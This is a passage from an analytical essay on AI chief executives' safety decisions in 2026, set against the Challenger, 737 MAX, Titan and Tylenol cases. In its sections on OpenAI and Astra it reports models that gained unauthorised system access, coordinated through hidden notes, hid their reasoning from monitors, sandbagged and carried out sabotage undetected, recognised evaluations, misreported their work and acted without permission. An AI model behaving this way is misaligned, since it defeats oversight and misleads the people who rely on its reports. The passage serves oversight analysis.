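Malmendier and Tate's method is also useful for judging fear, because it relies on costly choices instead of statements. Staying in the job is weak evidence for or against fear. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, argues that Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, undermines his own warnings by remaining there. Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built the technology as fast as possible. But someone who fears a takeover and expects OpenAI to continue regardless could stay because of that fear.

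A short delay is only slightly more informative about whether a chief executive's worry is sincere. If 80% of sincerely worried executives would delay a training run by six weeks, and 40% of those who mainly wanted to look responsible would too, then seeing that delay should raise an observer's confidence that the executive is sincere from 50% to 67%. If 30% of the sincere group but only 3% of the others would accept a year's delay while losing customers, seeing that delay should raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 91%.

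Several other observations would help to separate the two groups:

- The chief executive publishes, before the tests, which results would make the company stop, and then stops when those results appear.
- They hold back a model over a danger to outsiders that customers wouldn't notice, while a rival is selling something similar.
- They give their own board or an outside body the power to block a release. This says more than supporting a law, which would restrain rivals as well.
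- Their decisions change when their estimate of the risk does. If the estimate doubles and the launch schedule stays the same, the belief probably has little influence on the schedule.

Outsiders can't see most of this without help. In his September essay, Amodei admitted that although Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Embedded evaluators could check whether a safety objection had changed a decision or only delayed the announcement. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Gulf News reports that Altman promised similar oversight.

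Even if a chief executive's fear passes these tests, a successor inherits the authority without necessarily sharing the fear, and the published frameworks do not require a board to ask about it. Hassabis ran DeepMind as chief executive for more than a decade, but *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (The Irish Times, October 2026) gave his title as co-founder and chair.

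## What chief executives have released, delayed and withheld

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work on frontier models over safety, and OpenAI cancelled one model shortly before its planned launch. Because such choices set a company back, they can show whether a chief executive's fear of AI affects what the company does. Most of the delays lasted only weeks, though, and the companies seldom said who had made the decision.

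### Decisions before 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable English, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. This was a guess, since hardly anyone outside OpenAI had used the model. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay did little harm to its business because it had no product to sell.

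Anthropic probably gave up more in 2022. It trained the first version of its model Claude that spring and, by its own account in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), used it for safety research instead of releasing it. A 2024 TIME profile attributed the choice to Dario Amodei, who worried that a launch would set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed, an early form of the marginal risk argument. Nobody can say how much Anthropic lost by waiting, but the delay gave ChatGPT several months to become the best-known AI product in the world.

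The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the May 2024 launch date, and invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Outsiders learned of the dispute only because employees talked to the newspaper. OpenAI agreed that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

In July 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was delaying a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. The model had been due the following week, but he said it needed more testing in "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained the extra care by saying, "This one can't be deprecated." In the meantime, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible and concluded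 that even this copy did not reach its High threshold. It released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

### Contested launches at xAI and Google

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after removing antisemitic posts that its Grok chatbot had written on the social network X. Elon Musk presented the new model himself. The company published no report on dangerous capabilities at the launch, and TechCrunch reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had called its approach irresponsible and reckless. These critics worked for rivals, but they were complaining about something anyone could check. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had run such tests. It published a short account of the model's risks in August, when people had already been using the model for weeks.

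Google made a similar choice with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it opened to the public in March 2025 and called experimental. It published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused it of breaking promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google said it had kept its commitments.

Neither case shows that an executive overruled a safety objection. Both companies may have tested their models thoroughly and found nothing alarming. But outsiders couldn't judge either decision on the day it took effect, and neither company said who had approved the launch.

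### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected technology and cybersecurity companies would get its new model, Mythos Preview, because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to take this approach with a new model. Defenders could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar.

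By restricting Mythos, Anthropic gave up sales to everyone without access, at least for a time, though it has not published an estimate of the loss. The restriction may also have been good marketing, since it presented Mythos to large companies as unusually powerful and available to only a few of them. Safety concerns and marketing could each have led to the same decision, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of Amodei's motives.

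Two days after the announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. Amodei might count this as an example of his "race to the top", but OpenAI already had a pilot programme for trusted cybersecurity users, so it may have been following its own plans.

By November, Anthropic was selling one underlying model under two names. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone could use Fable, which had strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos. Under this arrangement, much of a chief executive's release decision becomes a series of smaller decisions about who gets which abilities. The arrangement depends on the public version's safeguards, because the dangerous abilities are still in the model.

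### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's decisions that August are unusually well documented, though nearly all the documents are its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after the Hugging Face breach in July, the company halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

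Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products for customers continued during the pause.

On the night of 6 August, tests of the upcoming model Astra led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability. The next day it announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI took this precaution while the test results were inconclusive, and confirmed the Critical rating more than three weeks later.

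OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two-week pause ended. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new security and safety requirements in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

The cost of the pause is uncertain. OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored (inference is running a model to produce output). Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but that excludes lost research time, which may have mattered more.

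It is also unclear how much foresight was behind the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but later said the two-week pause followed the incident. Forlini writes that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving each other notes on a message board that staff didn't know about. The pause is therefore evidence that OpenAI will stop after an accident, and the restrictions on Astra are better evidence that it will act on a warning.

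Altman publicly defended the slowdown, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki briefed reporters. Neither is on record as making the decision, although OpenAI's framework gives the final say to the chief executive or a delegate.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic argued this four days before OpenAI announced the pause. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection. OpenAI had a similar accident, and the chief executives of both companies warn about catastrophe.

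Staff may also have influenced OpenAI's choice. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. If he is right, even a chief executive who cared only about keeping researchers might have paused.

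### The release of Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

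OpenAI concluded in the same announcement that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Selected organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A small group of testers got access to its strongest cyber abilities.

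The evidence for release was mostly a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task | 56% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of internal coding work | — | About half as many as Sol |
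| Ability to hide its reasoning from monitors | Lower | Higher |

The first result is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the figure shows why the decision depended on OpenAI's other safeguards, which included classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts.

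The 0% result could miss rare misbehavior, since a model that misbehaves in 3% of such tests has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving. The result is also less reassuring if the model knows it is being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called Astra "remarkably aware of being evaluated" and described a dangerously capable model that researchers could neither understand nor confidently control.

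OpenAI itself disclosed the main evidence against release. Its researchers can read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, to check for bad intentions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

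OpenAI gave more weight to how Astra had behaved than to how well staff could monitor it. Its tests showed that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions, and the company wrote that these results "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but didn't specify the limit.

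There is a reasonable case for the release. Sol was already in use, and moving customers to a better-behaved model could reduce the number of incidents. But each incident could be worse with Astra, because it is much better at breaking into systems. The case is also weaker if Astra's good behaviour comes partly from recognising tests, and the loss of monitoring makes that harder to check.

TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quotes a post from around the launch in which Altman wrote that "caution is warranted" and that nobody fully understood the consequences of such capable AI. The evidence could be read two ways, and a more cautious person deciding on Astra could have waited for better monitoring without disputing any of OpenAI's test results.

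### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model at all. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of honesty and one of staying within its instructions. It sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to reach outside tools when this could be unsafe.

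This is probably the best example of restraint by either company in 2026. OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product that it expected to sell, because of faults that many customers might have tolerated in exchange for a more capable assistant. It did so just before its annual developer conference, where it usually announces new products.

However, OpenAI gave up less by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so customers already had new models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 was due, depending on the planned date in October.

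GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). The company was therefore still willing to sell very dangerous models, and had refused to sell another because its behaviour had deteriorated.

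OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It held back GPT-6.1 because staff had observed that the model was less honest and less obedient than its predecessor. A company that stops launches over bad behaviour it has observed, but not over a reduced ability to observe it, could end up releasing a model whose faults it cannot detect.

Jain explained the decision, but she may not have made it. Altman may have made it himself, accepted a recommendation or left it to someone else. Five days earlier he had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). He may already have known about GPT-6.1, or the speech may have made it harder to release a model with these results.

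### Anthropic's two delays in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run by six weeks, until January. The delay was more clearly precautionary than OpenAI's two-week pause because no security incident had forced it. Anthropic had also paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improved.

Only Anthropic has given an account of why it chose these measures and how ready the model otherwise was. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic announced a delay, but they can't easily check whether the training run would have been ready to start in November.

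The pause on releases was also well timed commercially. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it had a new model to sell and may have had no other ready. The pause will test Amodei's commitment when the next model is finished and the classifiers still aren't good enough, because waiting will then start to cost money.

Lifland forecast that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which makes the delay look almost pointless. The estimate relies on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which simulates how computing power and research effort produce more capable systems as AI does more of the research. The delay's effect is the difference between the simulated dates with and without it. Because nobody knows the right values for many inputs, the forecasters vary them across many simulations and report the median.

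A six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which is 5% to 7% of the delay, or about an hour and a half per day. Other research continues in the meantime, and Anthropic can apply the findings to the delayed run.

But the forecast only predicts when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and a delay can also affect how well the company is prepared for them. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft, it has reduced the risk even if the date moves by only two days. The delay has achieved little if the security work would have been finished by January anyway and Anthropic would have held the model back until then. Amodei could help outsiders judge which of these happened by publishing what the staff completed before training began.

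### What these decisions can show

The table lists the decisions in order. "Time lost" is the delay outsiders can measure, which may differ from the delay inside the company.

| Date | Model | Decision | Time lost | Who is publicly linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Released in stages | Nine months | Nobody in particular |
| Spring 2022 | First Claude | Held back | About a year | Amodei, in a press profile |
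| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Released after short testing | None | Nobody in particular |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Released before its safety documentation | None | Nobody in particular |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Released before its safety documentation | None | Musk presented the launch |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | Delayed | About three weeks | Altman announced it |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Restricted to chosen companies | Unclear | Nobody in particular |
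| August 2026 | OpenAI's latest models | Training paused | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Altman and the chief scientist defended it |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Released with added safeguards | Up to 27 days | A research vice president briefed reporters |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld | 17 to 47 days until the next version | The head of safety systems explained it |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's next model | Pretraining delayed | At least six weeks | Amodei announced it |
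| November 2026 | New Anthropic frontier models | General release paused | Open-ended | Amodei announced it |

These cases show that chief executives sometimes let safety concerns delay a product, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. A company has more reason to announce that it held a model back, which reassures customers, regulators and its own staff, than to announce that its chief executive approved one over an objection.

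Suppose safety staff object to ten releases in a year, and the chief executive agrees with them on four and overrules them on six. If the company announces the four refusals and nobody leaks the six approvals, outsiders see an executive who listened every time. The reports about GPT-4o, which came from unhappy employees, are a rare account of a release approved despite such objections. Some refusals might also stay private. OpenAI confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and Amodei mentioned a delay in Anthropic's internal use of a model without naming the model or giving a date.

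The last column shows who announced or explained a decision, which may not be who made it. For example, a chief executive can announce a delay that the safety team insisted on. No developer appears to have published both its advisers' recommendation on any of these models and the name of the person who accepted or rejected it. Without both, outsiders cannot tell whether the chief executive's final authority changed the outcome.

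Having a chief executive make the final decision would make a difference only where another decider would have chosen differently. An independent safety officer would probably have refused to release GPT-6.1 too, since OpenAI's own head of safety systems thought it fell short. The same officer might have delayed GPT-6 Astra until staff could monitor it better, or might have accepted OpenAI's argument that it behaved better than Sol. Nobody can rerun the decision to find out, and comparing companies doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their models, finances and staff as well as in who must approve a release.

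## When executives overruled safety objections in other industries

After a fatal accident in spaceflight, aviation or deep-sea diving, official investigators can often establish who objected, what evidence they had and who went ahead anyway. AI companies have not published this information about their own decisions. Staff had raised concerns before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and the implosion of the Titan submersible. Titan is the only one of these cases in which investigators found that the chief executive had personally heard the main technical objections beforehand and rejected them.

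### The night before Challenger's launch

NASA launched Challenger on 28 January 1986, and it broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had at first advised NASA not to launch.

In its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the Rogers Commission, appointed by President Reagan, used testimony to reconstruct the argument over whether to launch. On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at liftoff. Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, calculated that the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). After that flight, engineers had found blackened grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got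 past the first one.

In a teleconference that evening, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold makes an O-ring stiff, so it is slower to move into the gap and seal it. He compared this to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. His evidence had weaknesses, since gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, though less of it, and he couldn't quantify the danger. He had been trying to get better test data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, nevertheless recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

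Managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, disliked this advice. George Hardy said he was "appalled", but he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He also complained that NASA might have to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty.

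During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they realised they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said the company had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal the joint if the first did not.

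The NASA officials with final authority over the launch never heard about this argument. Late that night, Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. He considered the matter settled at his own level. Jesse Moore, the most senior official in the launch decision, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, didn't know either. Thomas testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

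The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". A more cautious person in Moore's job would not have changed the decision, because the engineers' objection stopped two levels below him.

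### Vaughan's rival explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident as a case of misconduct and came to believe that it was an honest mistake. She worked through an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). The commission had criticised Mulloy for repeatedly waiving a launch restriction after earlier O-ring damage. Vaughan found that a waiver was a formal procedure that followed an extra review, so Mulloy had been obeying NASA's rules. She also found that the engineers who opposed the launch had helped to approve earlier flights with damaged O-rings.

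She called the process behind these approvals the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually accepts departures from what it once expected. Engineers would find unexpected damage after a flight, treat it as a possible danger, analyse it, and conclude that the joint could tolerate that much. When the next flight succeeded, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging later cases. They repeated this for years, and no single step looked reckless to them.

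NASA's formal reviews followed the same pattern. Engineers argued all day at the lowest level of review, but by the top level their work had shrunk to two pages and a ten-minute discussion.

Vaughan thinks hindsight misled the commission. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify. Boisjoly, one of the seven, objected to Vaughan's account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

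He had a point. Years of accepted damage help explain why Mulloy found the warning unconvincing, but Lund still dropped his own recommendation within hours of a customer's complaint. The two explanations favour different remedies. If managers overruled sound advice, engineers need a way to stop work or take an objection to the head of the organisation. If the whole organisation had lowered its standards, that power would not have stopped the earlier flights, because the engineers approved them. Someone would also have to compare each new decision with the original standard, not just with the last flight.

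### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs. On each, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

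The fullest investigation is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. Its conclusions about Boeing's motives therefore deserve more caution than the company documents it draws on.

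Those documents include early warnings about MCAS. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2015, an engineer asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble, but Boeing kept the design. According to AirInsight (2020), the committee concluded that Boeing had either dismissed internal concerns about MCAS or handled them inadequately.

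Boeing was under pressure to finish the MAX quickly because its rival Airbus was already selling a more fuel-efficient aircraft. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed such training. The committee found that everyone working on the MAX could see the schedule pressure, and that Boeing had hidden the existence of MCAS from pilots and withheld important information from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

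No public evidence shows that Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive from 2015, knew about the simulator result or the engineer's question before the first crash. People well below him seem to have dealt with both. He can be held responsible for the pressure they worked under, but not for rejecting a warning he apparently never received.

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to respond if the flight-control software, MCAS, malfunctioned, and let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing rewrote the software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Boeing and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had known of a continuing safety problem with MCAS while assuring the public that the aircraft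 was safe. Both paid penalties without admitting or denying the findings, and shareholders sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety.

Boeing's senior management therefore kept the MAX in service knowing the danger, but the regulator agreed with the decision. The House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's engineers and management, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). An outside authority adds little protection if it depends on the company for information.

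### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, a small American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull instead of the usual steel or titanium. Stockton Rush ran the company, helped design the vessel and piloted it. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed, killing Rush and the four people with him.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had doubted the hull years earlier. He testified that the company fired him after he raised concerns, according to The Jerusalem Post. He filed a whistleblower complaint in 2018. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the lack of a timely government response a missed opportunity, because early intervention might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or abandon its expeditions.

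The warnings became more specific in 2019. On a test dive in the Bahamas, an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking, identified which part of the hull it came from and warned Rush that the damage could spread. Rush continued the dives. OceanGate's director of engineering then studied the data and refused to approve that year's trip to the Titanic. A large crack turned up during an inspection in May.

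OceanGate fired its director of engineering, then cancelled the trip and eventually replaced the hull. The director said Rush had told him that two board members wanted somebody to take responsibility for the failed hull, and that it would not be Rush.

There were warnings about the replacement hull too. In July 2022, people inside Titan heard a loud bang as it was surfacing, and four days later a strain gauge gave abnormal readings. OceanGate did not inspect the hull thoroughly. The company was short of money and had been spending passengers' fees on running costs as soon as it received them, so every cancelled dive was a problem. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports that financial pressure also led the company to leave Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter.

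The Coast Guard identified OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice as the main cause. It also blamed the company's use of firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. It found that Rush had been negligent and might have faced criminal charges if he had lived.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found in its *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* that OceanGate's idea of what was dangerous largely reflected Rush's worldview. The company had no independent safety officer and no outside body checking its work. The board thought that expert advice and a range of views could counter the effect of concentrating power in one person, but OceanGate tended to reject both.

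Rush risked his own life when he kept diving after the warnings of 2022, whereas AI chief executives usually don't risk theirs by releasing a model. The Coast Guard attributed his decision partly to overconfidence. One case can't show how other executives would act, but it is evidence against the hope that they will be cautious if they share the danger.

### Johnson & Johnson's recall of Tylenol

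Top managers have also accepted large losses for the sake of safety. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, that somebody had laced with cyanide. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled 31 million bottles nationwide, according to Retro Report. WGBH's *Tylenol bottles hard to open for 30 years* (2012) puts their value at about $100 million. The company could have argued that it wasn't to blame, because the poisoner had probably tampered with the bottles in shops.

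James Burke, the company's chairman and chief executive, led the response. At first, FBI and Food and Drug Administration officials reportedly advised him against a national recall, so he was more cautious than the government.

The recall also made commercial sense, because customers were already frightened. Alan Hilburg, who advised the company, recalled in Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) that managers expected the public to judge them on their response, whatever had caused the deaths. Public confidence had returned a year later, according to TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983). Burke faced an obvious danger that had already killed people, whereas Thiokol's managers had a disputed forecast.

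Burke's decision was also to stop selling a product, so it supports letting a chief executive halt a product more strongly than it supports letting one approve a product over objections. His later decision to sell capsules again, in tamper-resistant packaging, turned out worse. A woman in New York died from a poisoned Tylenol capsule in 1986, and the company stopped selling the capsules over the counter.

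### From proving a system safe to proving it unsafe

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. But on the night before the Challenger launch, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which he could not do. He realized only days later that the burden of proof had reversed.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such proof was impossible. Five of Challenger's six booster joints of this kind held on the day of the disaster, so anyone who had "proved" that all six would fail would have been wrong.

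The burden of proof can decide the outcome even when everybody agrees on the evidence. Suppose a team thinks a launch has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. The team would stop if the rule is to launch only when that chance is below 1%, but would launch if the rule is to stop only when disaster is more likely than not. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for any estimate between 1% and 50%.

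A record of success is weak evidence of safety. The 24 earlier shuttle flights could not rule out a serious risk, because even if each flight had a 12% chance of disaster, there would be about a 5% chance (0.88²⁴) of completing all 24 safely.

The same shift happened in the other two disasters. Two days after the second MAX crash, the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, as though critics had to provide one. It reversed that position the next day. OceanGate had never shown that its acoustic sensors would give enough warning of a hull failure, but it kept diving on the assumption that they would. Titan's occupants could have needed three and a half hours to surface and get out, but the hull failed about five seconds after their last message reached the support ship.

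AI companies' safety frameworks mostly put the burden of proof on the developer, which must have adequate safeguards before it proceeds. OpenAI applied this standard in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. Dario Amodei has pledged to stop if Anthropic comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. His pledge puts the burden on those who object, because development continues until somebody convinces him that safety is impossible. The marginal risk argument can also shift the burden to objectors, if safety staff have to show that a release would add to the danger from rivals' models.

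Normalization of deviance is a particular risk when a developer compares each model mainly with the one before it, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Astra. If a company accepts eight new models in a row, each 10% harder to monitor than its predecessor, the last will be more than twice as hard to monitor as the original (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), although nobody approved a change of that size.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

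Investigators study disasters, but they seldom hold an inquiry into a safety objection that turned out to be mistaken. This makes it hard to tell how much weight an objection deserves. The table shows two hypothetical industries that each carry out 1,000 launches and have ten disasters.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Launches that went ahead over an objection | 200 | 900 |
| Disasters among those launches | 9 | 9 |
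| Risk after an objection | 4.5% | 1% |
| Disasters among the other launches | 1 in 800 | 1 in 100 |
| Risk without an objection | 0.125% | 1% |

In a hypothetical industry A, disaster is 36 times as likely when executives overrule a safety objection, while in industry B it is no more likely. An investigator who looked only at disasters could still find that an overruled objection preceded nine out of ten of them in both industries.

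NASA often listened to safety objections. Vaughan notes that it had postponed Challenger's last flight three times and the flight before that seven times, and that the booster engineers had once secured a two-month delay. Challenger, the 737 MAX and Titan show how overruling safety staff can lead to disaster, but they are no basis for estimating how often this happens.

AI companies face similar pressures: impatient customers, strong rivals, and specialists who can describe a danger but can't measure it precisely. But at Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate receives the safety assessment directly, so both should be less likely to repeat NASA's failure to pass an objection up to the decision-maker. Their chief executives are closer to Rush's position, because they can hear a warning and reject it, although both companies have boards, internal reviewers and far more staff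 who would notice.

Thiokol's engineers also had a simple remedy, which was to wait for a warmer day. Waiting alone doesn't make a model safer.

Mistakes in AI can be easier or harder to correct than those in the other industries. A developer that notices a fault can restrict a model on its own servers within hours, whereas NASA could not call back a shuttle after igniting its boosters. But regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and nobody could withdraw every copy of a model whose weights had been published.

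## The board's power to reverse a decision or remove the chief executive

A board that disagrees with a chief executive about a dangerous model can use a reversal right to overturn the decision while leaving the chief executive in the job, or use its removal power to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board has both powers but is publicly known to have used only removal power. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and the company announced his return four days later.

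Dismissing the chief executive is a clumsy way to stop a launch, because a successor may approve the same model. The board also has to defend a judgment about someone's whole conduct when its real concern may be one set of test results. A reversal is narrower, but it relies on the power to dismiss, because the board has little else to threaten if the chief executive ignores it. A chief executive can also respond to a reversal by offering to resign, which shifts the argument from one model to who runs the company.

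### What a reversal needs

For a reversal to prevent harm, four conditions have to hold:

- The directors learn about the decision, the evidence and any objections while they can still act.
- Enough of them understand the evidence to question management's account of it, or they have independent advisers who do.
- They vote before the release, or soon enough afterwards that withdrawing the model still helps.
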